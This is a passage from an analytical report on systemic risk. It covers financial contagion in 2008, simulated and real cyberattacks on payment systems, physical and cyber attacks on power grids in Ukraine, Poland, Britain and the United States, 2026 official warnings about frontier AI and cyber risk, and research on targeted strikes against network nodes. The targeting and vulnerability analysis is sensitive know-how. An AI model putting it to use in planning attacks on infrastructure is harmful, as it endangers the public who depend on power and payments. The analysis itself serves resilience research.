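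The crisis became much worse after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. One American money market fund, a type of fund that many investors treated like a bank account, had put just over 1% of its assets into Lehman's debt and could no longer pay back a full dollar per share. Investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds within weeks, although most of those had lost nothing on Lehman.

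Money market funds had been buying the short-term debt that companies issue to pay wages and suppliers, so the withdrawals made it harder for ordinary companies to borrow. Banks were also lending less. Ivashina and Scharfstein (2010) found that new loans to large American borrowers fell by 47% between the third and fourth quarters of 2008. Households and firms put off buying cars and machinery, which make up a large share of world trade. The World Trade Organization estimated that the volume of trade fell by about 12% in 2009, the steepest drop since the Second World War.

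### How losses pass between institutions

The most obvious channel is a chain of defaults. If bank A fails while owing money to bank B, B takes a loss. If that loss exceeds B's capital (what it owns minus what it owes), B fails too.

Forced sales by one institution can harm others that have no dealings with it. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $5 of capital, and wants to keep capital at 5% of assets. A loss of $1 leaves it with $99 of assets and $4 of capital, which supports only $80 of assets, so it has to sell $19 worth. If these sales push down the price of its remaining assets by 1%, it loses another 80 cents and has to sell again. Every other bank that owns the same assets also loses 1% of their value.

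The third channel is withdrawal of funding. A bank that borrows overnight and lends for years depends on its lenders renewing their loans every day. If they stop, it has to sell assets quickly at whatever price it can get, even if it was sound beforehand. IMF (2009) summarises Blanchard's view that the crisis grew mainly through two kinds of asset sale, one to pay investors who were withdrawing money and the other to restore capital ratios.

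How far losses spread depends on how much capital institutions start with. IMF (2009) gives the extreme example of specialised bond insurers, which had $34 billion of capital at the end of 2006 to back insurance on more than $3 trillion of assets. Claims equal to little more than 1% of the insured amount would have wiped them out, much as a small extra load can trip a power line that is already running close to its limit.

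### How much of the damage was contagion

Reading the ratio of 20 as an amplification factor overstates contagion. Many banks held the same mortgage securities and would have lost money even if no bank had harmed another. Ireland, Spain and Britain also had their own housing booms. These common exposures correspond to the common-cause failures described earlier.

The $250 billion also leaves out most of the fall in house prices. Baseline Scenario (2008), an analysis written during the crisis, assumed that American housing worth $23 trillion would lose a quarter of its value, or $5.75 trillion. If households cut spending by 1 to 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $60 billion to $180 billion, which was too little to explain the crisis. But Mian, Rao and Sufi (2013) estimated the response at 5 to 7 cents, which implies a cut of $290 billion to $400 billion a year.

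If spending stayed that low for three years, the total would be roughly $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Counting this as direct damage lowers the amplification factor from about 20 to 4 or 5. The three-year duration is an assumption, and the banking crisis caused part of the fall in house prices, so the true factor could be higher.

There is also good evidence that contagion caused much of the damage. Japanese banks owned few subprime securities, yet Japan's output fell by more than 5% in 2009, about twice the American fall, because foreign customers bought far fewer of its cars and machines. Within the United States, Chodorow-Reich (2014) compared firms that usually borrowed from troubled lenders with firms that borrowed from healthier ones. He estimated that the loss of credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the year after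 Lehman failed.

The crisis therefore did harm worldwide, with losses several times the direct damage, but it was not a global catastrophe. Its trigger was also far larger than any cyberattack so far. The initial $250 billion was more than 40 times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike failure to large American companies. An attacker could hardly destroy that much value directly, and would need to stop payments or frighten lenders instead.

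### What network models add

Allen and Gale (2000) showed how the pattern of links between banks affects the spread of defaults. In their model, banks in four regions hold deposits with one another so that a region short of cash can draw on the others. If the banks form a ring, each with a deposit in only one neighbour, the whole loss from a failed bank falls on one other bank. That bank may fail and pass a loss to the next, until all four have failed. If every bank holds deposits in all the others, three banks share the loss and may all survive.

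Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that dense connections between banks make the financial system more stable when shocks are small, but less stable when a shock is big enough. The links spread a small loss thinly, but they also carry a large one to every bank. In a simplified example, ten connected banks share any loss equally, and each can absorb a loss of 5. If one bank loses 40, all ten survive, but if it loses 60, all ten fail. Without the connections, only the bank that took the loss would fail in either case.

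| Total loss | All ten banks connected | Two separate groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | None fail | None fail |
| 40 | None fail | Five fail |
| 60 | All ten fail | Five fail |

Connections between the banks protect them against losses of up to 50, but when losses are larger, they bring down banks that would have survived on their own. A connected system's record of absorbing small losses for years is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a large one. Attacking many banks at once is also more dangerous than attacking the same banks a year apart, because the banks have no time to rebuild their capital.

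Default chains by themselves probably add little to a crisis, however. Glasserman and Young (2015) reached this conclusion without needing to know who had lent to whom. A bank's owners bear its losses first, up to the amount of its capital. Its creditors bear the rest, and only some of those creditors are other banks. In the simplest case,

loss passed to other banks ≤ β × (A − w)

where A is the value of the bank's assets outside the banking system, w is its capital, and β is the share of its debts that it owes to other banks. With assets of 1,000, capital of 50 and β of 0.15, the most it can pass on is 142.5, even if all those assets become worthless. Three other banks with capital of 50 each could not all fail as a result. If it loses a more plausible 100, only 7.5 reaches other banks.

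Glasserman and Young applied their method to 50 large European banks and found that groups of banks were generally more likely to fail from their own losses than from losses passed on by another bank. They also point out that the bound leaves out runs and falling asset prices, which can do much more damage. This fits what happened in September 2008, when one fund's loss of less than $1 billion on Lehman preceded withdrawals of about $300 billion from other funds.

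### A simulated attack on payments

An attack that prevents a large bank from paying what it owes could cut off funding without causing any bank to default. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) simulated this in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire handled about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, and the five most active banks sent nearly half of it.

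In the simulation, one of those five banks can't send payments for a day but still receives them, because Fedwire credits its account whether or not its computers work. Money piles up there while other banks run short. Eisenbach and colleagues replayed each day of 2018 without the bank's outgoing payments, and counted another bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day well below their usual level.

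On average, 6% of the other institutions were impaired, but they included some very large ones and held 38% of bank assets. In the published version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average impact at 31% of the network. "Impaired" here means short of reserves, which is much less severe than bankruptcy. The baseline assumes that nobody reacts, so it leaves out both panic and help from the central bank.

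When the simulated banks instead held back payments to protect themselves, the number of impaired banks hardly rose, but the payments they failed to make could exceed 2.5 times a day's American GDP. That is roughly $140 billion, or only about 5% of what Fedwire handles on an average day, and many of those payments would eventually be made.

Duration matters more. Over five days, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion to $1 trillion, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. If missed payments turned into legal disputes or failed trades, some banks could take real losses. For one in twenty affected banks, the shortfall would be at least 37% of core capital.

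Knowledge of the payment system helps an attacker only moderately. Attacks on the worst days of the year did about 11% more damage than on a typical day, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. The choice of target made more difference. When the simulation disabled a technology company that served several large and medium-sized banks, an average of 60% of banks by assets became impaired.

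Eisenbach and colleagues also found that on 9% of days, there was a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, that would impair at least one of the largest institutions if they all failed to pay. Adding American branches of foreign banks below the same size raised this to 72% of days. An attacker would have to know which group to hit and disable all of it on the right day.

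### A real attack on a service provider

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies a real attack on a company that many banks relied on to send payments through Fedwire. After attackers broke in, the company shut down its systems for several days to contain the damage. The paper does not name the company or give the date. It compares banks that used the company with banks that did not, then examines whether the second group suffered because payments from the first were missing.

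On the first day, which was the worst, the provider's customers sent 33% fewer payments than other banks, worth 46% less. This was because their staff had to switch to slower manual methods, which needed authorisation and identity checks, not because the banks were short of money. Without the switch, the banks would have sent nothing, and the share of all Fedwire payments disrupted would have been 0.7% instead of 0.32%.

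The disruption spread to other banks, which received less money than usual from the provider's customers. The shortfalls were largest at the banks that normally relied most on those customers. Smaller banks with low reserves borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. The affected banks passed on little of the shortage because the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and they used the extra hours to catch up on their own payments.

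This is strong evidence that a prepared payment system can contain a moderate attack. It is weaker evidence about an attack on the core of the system. The biggest American banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, and Kotidis left them out of the comparison. Ten banks account for 60% of Fedwire's payments, and the attack stopped none of those banks. The simulation does not conflict with this result, because it describes a much larger shock without the defences that worked here. Insurers' scenarios in which attacks on payments cost trillions of dollars likewise assume a far wider and longer disruption than this one.

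### Stopping a financial cascade

A central bank can create money, so it can cover almost any shortfall at a solvent bank. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds that it had already paid for. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the problem did not spread. Grid operators have no comparable way to cover a power shortage, because electricity has to be generated.

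The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed offices and communications in New York's financial district but did not start a financial cascade. Banks delayed payments, and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending reached about $45 billion the next day, compared with a normal level well under $1 billion. Stock exchanges stayed shut until the following Monday. Share prices fell sharply when trading resumed, but the S&P 500 was back above its pre-attack level within four weeks.

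In 2008 the authorities acted on a much larger scale. The US Treasury guaranteed money market funds four days after Lehman failed, which slowed the withdrawals. The Federal Reserve also lent dollars to foreign central banks, which passed them on to commercial banks in their own countries. These loans peaked at more than $550 billion. The rescue worked across borders because the central banks trusted one another, but it came too late to prevent a world recession.

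Authorities can also interrupt a panic by closing banks, and exchanges can cancel trades. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week while officials decided which were sound. Within two weeks of the banks reopening, people had redeposited more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

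A central bank can correct its own ledger more easily than it can reverse a payment between banks once the money has moved on. Fedwire payments are final, so the recipient can spend the money at once. In 2016, thieves used fraudulent messages to send about $101 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Banks quickly recovered the $20 million that went to Sri Lanka, but most of the $81 million sent to the Philippines disappeared through casinos.

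### When lending is not enough

Emergency lending can give a bank cash, but it can't restore the bank's records. If an attacker secretly alters account balances, the bank may not know what it owes or what it can offer as security for a loan. Eisenbach and colleagues think such a bank would probably stop sending payments, because it could not reverse them, and rebuild its records with its customers and other banks. Officials might have to declare a bank holiday to give it time. Backups may not help much if the changes went unnoticed for weeks, because they would contain the changes too.

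Recovery also needs working computers. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in October 2026 that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), the Bank is working with lenders on "bare metal" recovery, in which core services run on systems entirely separate from a bank's normal technology. Central banks also need working computers to lend. An operational error at the Federal Reserve stopped Fedwire for several hours in February 2021.

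When depositors lose trust in a bank, they can withdraw money faster than the bank can borrow to replace it. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, together more than four-fifths of its deposits. The bank had not pledged enough collateral to the Federal Reserve to borrow in time, and regulators closed it. Two days later, the government guaranteed all of its deposits.

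A cyberattack might produce a slower run on the bank it hits, because customers can't withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down. But Eisenbach and colleagues warn that if nobody knows which banks the attackers have reached, customers may withdraw from healthy ones. Officials could calm customers by declaring particular banks safe, if they know which banks are safe and people believe them.

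### Warnings about AI in 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains the change. Banks have relied on having weeks to install a software fix before criminals learn to exploit the flaw, but AI can cut that time to hours. AI also makes attacks cheaper, so more of them may succeed at the same time, particularly where many banks use the same software or supplier.

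This argument is mostly about common causes. Financial stability has depended on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping. If they begin to overlap, the combined loss could be too large for the system to share, as in the last row of the table above. Hurried fixes may also cause outages.

The ESRB also describes a hypothetical attack in which a state disables payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to frighten the public. The damage is severe and systemic, but the scenario assumes that backup arrangements are inadequate, and the ESRB doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is. It expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

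The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, reached a similar conclusion. In an August letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers, the FSB (2026) called the effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey urged firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once or in technology they share.

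In October, the International Monetary Fund warned that an attack on a critical service or institution could undermine confidence and spread quickly through markets. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports one of the few measurements in this debate, which came from the IMF: in over 70% of cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. This figure shows that defenders have less time, but it doesn't measure how often an exploited flaw leads to a financial cascade.

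The consequences would also depend on the state of the markets. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, list cyberattacks, rising government bond yields and heavy borrowing to invest in AI shares as risks, and argue that underlying weaknesses could determine how much damage any of these does. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England likewise sees a growing chance that several weaknesses will cause trouble at once, though it notes that recent market swings had spilled over only slightly from one market to another and that the British financial system had held up. If an attack came during a market panic, lenders would already be looking for a reason to withdraw.

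## The record of deliberate attacks on infrastructure

Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, in what C4ISRNET (2017) calls the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. Attackers have since tried to disable power and water systems in several other countries. Outside Ukraine, the worst of these attacks blacked out one county or part of one city, and several caused no outages.

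### Cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid hit three regional distribution companies within half an hour. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, concluded that the attack probably followed extensive reconnaissance. The attackers also broke into three other organisations without disrupting their operations. The outage lasted more than six hours, according to HITB's *Russia plans “massive cyberattacks” on critical infrastructure, Ukraine warns*, and NDTV reported that the companies were still operating under constraints more than two months later. The US government attributed this attack and another in 2016 to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service (Humphreys, 2024, *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid*).

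The blackout did not spread beyond the customers the attackers had disconnected, so its amplification factor was close to 1. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on a grid, and this reduction was too small to cause the kind of voltage problem that brought down Spain's grid.

The 2016 attack blacked out part of Kyiv around midnight on 17 December. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports that the head of the national grid operator said the loss was 200 MW, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption. Engineers switched to manual control and restored full power in about 75 minutes. CyberScoop put the number affected at more than 100,000, although a fifth of Kyiv's population would be over half a million.

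This time the GRU wrote its commands into software instead of having people enter them during the attack. In principle, that would let it attack many more sites at once. But Humphreys reports that programming errors contributed to the attack's failure, and the attack did less damage than the one a year earlier.

In April 2022, a third GRU attack reached nine substations before Ukrainian defenders stopped it. Hackers caused another outage later that year, during a period of missile strikes. Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called it an example of Russia coordinating cyberattacks with missile strikes, according to NBC News' *Russian hackers cut power to some Ukrainians last year, government official says*. He did not disclose how many people lost power.

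### Missiles and drones against the same grid

Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine are the hardest test any national grid has faced from an attacker. Humphreys counts nearly 600 attacks on electricity infrastructure in the year after the February 2022 invasion, mostly on transmission equipment. The strikes intensified in October 2022. The attackers knew the system well because Ukraine's grid had been synchronised with Russia's until the invasion. Humphreys says that expert Russian analysis apparently informed the strikes, which seemed intended to break the grid into small, unstable islands.

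By early 2023, strikes had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory. Available generating capacity had fallen from 37.6 GW to 13.6 GW during 2022, partly because Russian troops had captured power stations. Between 10 October and 31 December 2022, the average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity, or about 42% of the time.

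If 30 million people lived in government-held areas, five weeks without power for each of them comes to about a billion person-days of outage. That is about 20 times the total for the North American blackout of 2003 and nearly four times Puerto Rico's after Hurricane Maria, but only about an eighth of the total if the whole world lost electricity for one day.

The death rate in accidental blackouts, roughly 10 per million person-days, would imply about 10,000 deaths in those three months. This estimate is probably too high, because rolling cuts of several hours let people heat their homes and charge equipment in between, which makes them easier to survive than an unbroken outage. Deaths from the war itself would also make the estimate very hard to check.

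Some Russian strikes on Ukraine's grid set off cascades. On 23 November 2022, strikes made the grid so unstable that Ukraine's nuclear power stations disconnected, and most of the country lost power. More than half of Moldova, which depended on Ukraine's grid, also lost power although no missile had hit it, but the outage did not spread to the rest of Europe.

But most of the person-days without power came from destruction and rationing, as Ukraine went months without enough working equipment to supply everyone. The damage largely scaled with the resources Russia put into the attacks, and Russia has had to keep firing missiles to sustain it. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas et al., 2025) reports that Ukraine had lost over half its pre-invasion generating capacity by early summer 2024 but had avoided a system-wide collapse.

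Russia continued its attacks on Ukraine with eight large waves of strikes in October and November 2025, and scheduled power cuts lasted up to 18 hours a day, according to UN News (2025). The following winter was Ukraine's coldest since 2010. United Nations in Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* reports that many people lost heating and hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C.

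United Nations in Ukraine reported that millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day throughout January 2026. If they had four hours a day, every million of them lost about 26 million person-days of electricity, more than was lost in the entire Iberian blackout.

On 3 November 2026, Russia carried out its largest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* reports that Russia struck ten regions and that three thermal power stations stopped generating. Most regions still had hourly power cuts at the end of the month, according to UNN's *Russia attacked energy infrastructure in six regions*.

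UA.NEWS's *DTEK Set a Record* reports that the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households that month, its highest monthly total of the war. Nearly 4 million of those were in the Odesa region, which had only about 2.4 million inhabitants before the invasion. The total must therefore count many households several times, which suggests that crews were quickly repairing a network that Russia kept damaging.

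### Gunfire and arson

A few people with guns can cause a blackout comparable to the one in Ukraine in 2015. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in one North Carolina county cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for four days. A woman who relied on an oxygen machine died, and the authorities ruled her death a homicide. The blackout covered nearly the whole county but did not reach neighbouring counties.

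An earlier shooting did more damage to equipment but had almost no effect on customers. In April 2013, attackers in California damaged 17 large transformers at one substation. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power around the substation, but repairs took nearly a month and the damage cost more than $15 million.

The motives vary. On Christmas Day 2022, two men in Washington State vandalised four substations and cut power to more than 14,000 customers, apparently so that they could burgle a business during the outage. In February 2023, the FBI arrested two neo-Nazis who had planned to attack several substations around Baltimore and hoped to ruin the city. They had no interest in limiting the damage, but an informant had exposed the plan.

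Europe has had similar attacks. In January 2026, arsonists in Berlin burned power cables and cut off about 45,000 households in freezing weather, some for more than four days. As in North Carolina, the outage lasted that long because crews had to repair physical damage. It did not spread to the rest of the city.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to damage more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

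The wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to destroy data. Nobody lost heating, even though the attackers had been inside the plant's network for a long time and could move through it freely.

An attack on a smaller heating plant the same month came closer to succeeding. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant serving 50,000 residents. The staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and the heat supply continued. The investigation took more than three months, and the public did not hear of this attack until August.

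CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group that analysts connect with Russia's Federal Security Service. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had blamed a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). Either way, the targets suggest that the attackers wanted to cut off people's heating in midwinter, but they did not succeed.

### Attacks on connected equipment in 2026

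A British power plant stopped for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack that The Telegraph attributed to hackers connected with Iran. The government confirmed the incident but had not formally attributed it to anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The grid obtained the electricity elsewhere. Envirotec (2026) reported that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power.

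Around the same time, hackers attacked more than 30 community water utilities in the United States, as Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* describes incidents in 12 states, with flooding and low water pressure in some places and advice to boil drinking water in others. American officials told reporters they suspected Iran.

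The water attacks covered a wide area because the attackers hit many separate utilities, so the number of states affected does not measure how far failures cascaded.

The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 was a clear common-cause failure. Overnight, refrigerators and freezers in about 700 stores heated up instead of cooling, and some of the equipment caught fire. The stores belonged to competing chains but used refrigeration controllers from the same manufacturer, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

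The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* follows one shop in Normandy. Its equipment was working again the same day, but the manager threw away €3,000 of food and expected to need nearly a week to restock. If every store had lost that much, the total would be about €2 million. NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* reports that the head of the Intermarché chain suggested losses could reach tens of millions. Larger stores, damaged equipment and lost sales could explain some of the difference, but his figure was an early estimate.

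No group publicly claimed responsibility, and investigators have not confirmed that the attackers used AI. The attack did not cause a food shortage, because most French supermarkets were unaffected. The Monoprix chain, for example, reported trouble at about 5% of its stores.

### How attacks compare with accidents

The person-days in this table are rough estimates, based on assumptions of 2.5 people per customer in the 2015 attack and a steady return of power in North Carolina and Berlin.

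| Attack | Means | People without power | Duration | Person-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | State hackers | About 560,000 | About 6 hours | About 140,000 |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | State hackers | 100,000 to 580,000 | Up to 75 minutes | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire | About 100,000 | Up to 4 days | About 200,000 |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson | About 100,000 | Just over 4 days at most | About 200,000 |
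| Britain, July 2026 | Hackers, suspected links to Iran | None | Generator stopped for 4 days | 0 |
| Ukraine, October to December 2022 | Hundreds of missiles and drones | About 30 million | 5 weeks on average | About 1 billion |

Excluding the missile campaign, these attacks add up to fewer than 600,000 person-days. The accidental Iberian blackout caused about 40 times as many in under a day. The comparison is somewhat skewed towards accidents, because grids have millions of opportunities to fail by accident and only the worst failures become famous. Even so, grids are capable of large cascades, and no attacker is known to have caused one on purpose in peacetime.

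Counting person-days of outage also leaves out attacks that disrupt something other than electricity. The NotPetya worm cost businesses billions of dollars without causing a blackout. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks, so most of the damage came from how the company and the public reacted.

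### Why the damage has stayed small

In both cyberattacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine before the invasion, engineers could restore power by hand, which probably best explains why the outages were short. Manual restoration carries some risk, because in 2016 the engineers had to reconnect substations without a full view of the system and could have damaged equipment. It also requires enough trained staff, and Jermalavičius and colleagues recommend that energy companies keep this expertise in-house even when outsourcing is cheaper.

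Spare capacity and preparation help explain how Ukraine survived the missile campaign, which destroyed equipment that manual control could not replace. The grid had been built for Soviet heavy industry and had more capacity than it needed, as well as alternative routes into cities. The grid operator had stockpiled equipment, built reserve control centres and modelled how the grid would work at different levels of destruction. It also said its crews cut the time to install a large transformer from two or three months to three or four days.

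The war also reduced stress on the grid, because electricity demand fell by about 40% soon after the invasion as factories closed and millions of people left. In the branching model, this lower demand kept λ down even as missiles removed capacity. Air defences and foreign equipment also helped a great deal. But a grid that lost the same equipment while demand stayed high might have failed, so Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about how a fully loaded grid would withstand a surprise attack.

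Attackers' lack of skill probably explains much of the gap for cyberattacks. Humphreys writes that hackers struggled to understand how computers and physical equipment interacted at their targets, even after extensive reconnaissance. Industrial systems vary more than office computers, so an attack that works at one site may fail at the next. Attackers usually cannot test an attack at full scale without revealing it. Lack of skill is also the obstacle that AI might reduce most, which is why officials have warned about AI-written attack code.

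Restraint is harder to observe, because an attacker who holds back can cause the same limited damage as one who lacks the access to do more. Iran had plenty of reason to retaliate in 2026. American and Israeli airstrikes had begun in February, and The Irish Times (2026) notes that Britain had allowed the United States to launch "defensive" operations from British bases. Yet the suspected Iranian attack stopped one generator that the grid barely needed. The Telegraph suggested that the hackers may have wanted to demonstrate what they could do. They may instead have attacked the only plant they could reach.

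Attackers may also hold back for fear of unintended consequences. An hour before the 2022 invasion, Russia attacked a satellite network that Ukraine used, and the loss of communications affected wind turbines in Germany. Humphreys notes that malware designed to spread can reach countries able to retaliate. The designers of Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, seem to have planned for this. The worm infected tens of thousands of computers around the world but damaged equipment only where it detected the setup it was designed to target.

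The war in Ukraine provides some evidence on whether states have held back from crippling cyberattacks or been unable to carry them out. By October 2022, Russia was openly trying to destroy Ukraine's electricity supply and had little reason to restrain its hackers, yet its missiles did vastly more damage than its cyberattacks. This suggests that crippling a defended grid by hacking is difficult, even for an experienced state that has studied the grid for years. However, Russia may have put less effort into hacking because missiles were working, or saved its best tools for NATO countries.

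The number of cases is too small to settle much by statistics. Four cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid, the Polish campaign and the British attack make six. If each had had a one in ten chance of blacking out more than a million people, there would still be a 53% chance that none of the six did:

0.9⁶ = 0.53

Even if each attack had a 39% chance of success, all six would fail about one time in twenty. Six attacks are too few to detect a true chance of 1% or 2%, which could still matter greatly if attacks became common. The six attacks also differed greatly, and the British one could not have caused a large blackout by stopping that generator alone.

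Many more attacks must have failed without being publicly reported. C4ISRNET reports that Ukraine's president counted 6,500 cyberattacks in the two months around the 2016 blackout, although most were probably minor and unrelated to the grid. The British incident reached the public only through a newspaper, and the generator was far too small to be legally required to report it. Large blackouts are much harder to hide than failed attacks, so the public record probably overstates how often attackers succeed.

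### Access that states have not used

The strongest reason to distrust the record is that states have broken into infrastructure without yet disrupting it. In February 2024, American and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept some of this access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying.

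China has publicly denied this, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had similarly placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

States that hold this kind of access have good reasons not to use it in peacetime. An attack would reveal how they got in and invite retaliation, and it might start a war. The absence of a major cyberattack on the American or Russian grid is therefore only weak evidence that one is impossible.

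Access alone does not guarantee a large effect. The attack on the Polish heating plant is one of the few public cases in which attackers tried to use long-held access to cause destruction, and they failed to interrupt the plant's supply. Volt Typhoon's access might be more effective, especially if it let China disrupt many utilities at once, but neither its intrusions nor the failed Polish attack shows how far the damage would spread.

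The argument applies much less to small groups. The pair who planned to attack Baltimore wanted as much destruction as possible and had no country to protect from retaliation. Restraint therefore does not explain why people like them have not blacked out a continent. Limited skill, arrests and the small number of attempts are more likely reasons, and these could change even if attackers' aims stayed the same.

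An attack that used dormant access in many countries at once would also weaken one of the defences that worked in Ukraine. Foreign governments and companies supplied transformers, spare parts and electricity while their own grids were running normally. If they needed those supplies at home, they would have far less to send.

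## Simulations of attacks on chosen targets

Few attackers have had both detailed knowledge of a power grid and the means to disable many parts of it at once. Russia had both in Ukraine, but nobody can say how much damage the same missiles would have done if they had hit substations at random. Simulations allow that comparison. Researchers remove ten random parts of a model grid, then ten chosen parts, and compare the losses:

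advantage of targeting = damage from a chosen strike ÷ average damage from random strikes of the same size

The ratio depends on the size of the strike as well as on the grid. An attacker who could destroy everything would gain nothing by choosing targets, so the ratio would be 1.

### Networks with hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about four links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. They removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

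In the scale-free network, losing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the path length, while losing a random 5% left it unchanged because nearly all of those nodes had few links. In the more even network, the two kinds of loss had about the same effect. On a map of the Internet at the time, losing the 2.5% of nodes with the most links more than tripled the path length, while a random loss of 2.5% had no effect.

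Targeting therefore helps an attacker most when a few nodes matter far more than the rest, as Motter and Lai also found for overload cascades. Power grids may not be uneven enough for targeting to help much. Studies disagree about whether the number of links per substation follows a power law, and the European grid modelled in *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* (Moussawi, Derzsy and colleagues, 2017) averages only 2.9 links per station, with fairly little variation.

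Path length is also a poor measure of whether people have electricity. A message on the Internet can still arrive by a longer route, whereas a town close to a power station on the map can lose its supply because the lines between them are overloaded. In the 2000 study, removing a node did not change the load on any other node, so there were no cascades of overload.

### Comparing maps with power flows

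Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much these differences matter. They used a standard test network and 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by one of four rules, such as choosing the nodes with the most links or those carrying the most power.

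They measured the damage in three ways. Two were topological, meaning they used only the map of connections: path length, and the share of generators that a typical node could no longer reach. For the third, they calculated how power would reroute after each failure, disconnected any overloaded lines, and added up the unserved demand.

| Ten nodes removed | Average blackout, as a share of the area's demand |
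| --- | --- |
| Those carrying the most power | 72% |
| Random | 20% |
| Those carrying the least power | 5% |

Targeting the busiest nodes did 3.6 times as much damage as striking at random. Some of that difference is direct damage, since losing a busy substation cuts off a lot of power even if nothing else fails. Ten nodes is also a large strike on an area this size, at 0.7% to 3% of all its nodes.

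The topological measures only loosely matched the results of the power-flow model. Across all the simulations, the correlation between lost connections to generators and blackout size was 0.48, so lost connections explained less than a quarter of the variation. Many strikes that cut few connections caused very large blackouts. The measures also differed on which targets mattered most, so a utility that relied on the wrong one could spend its security budget in the wrong places.

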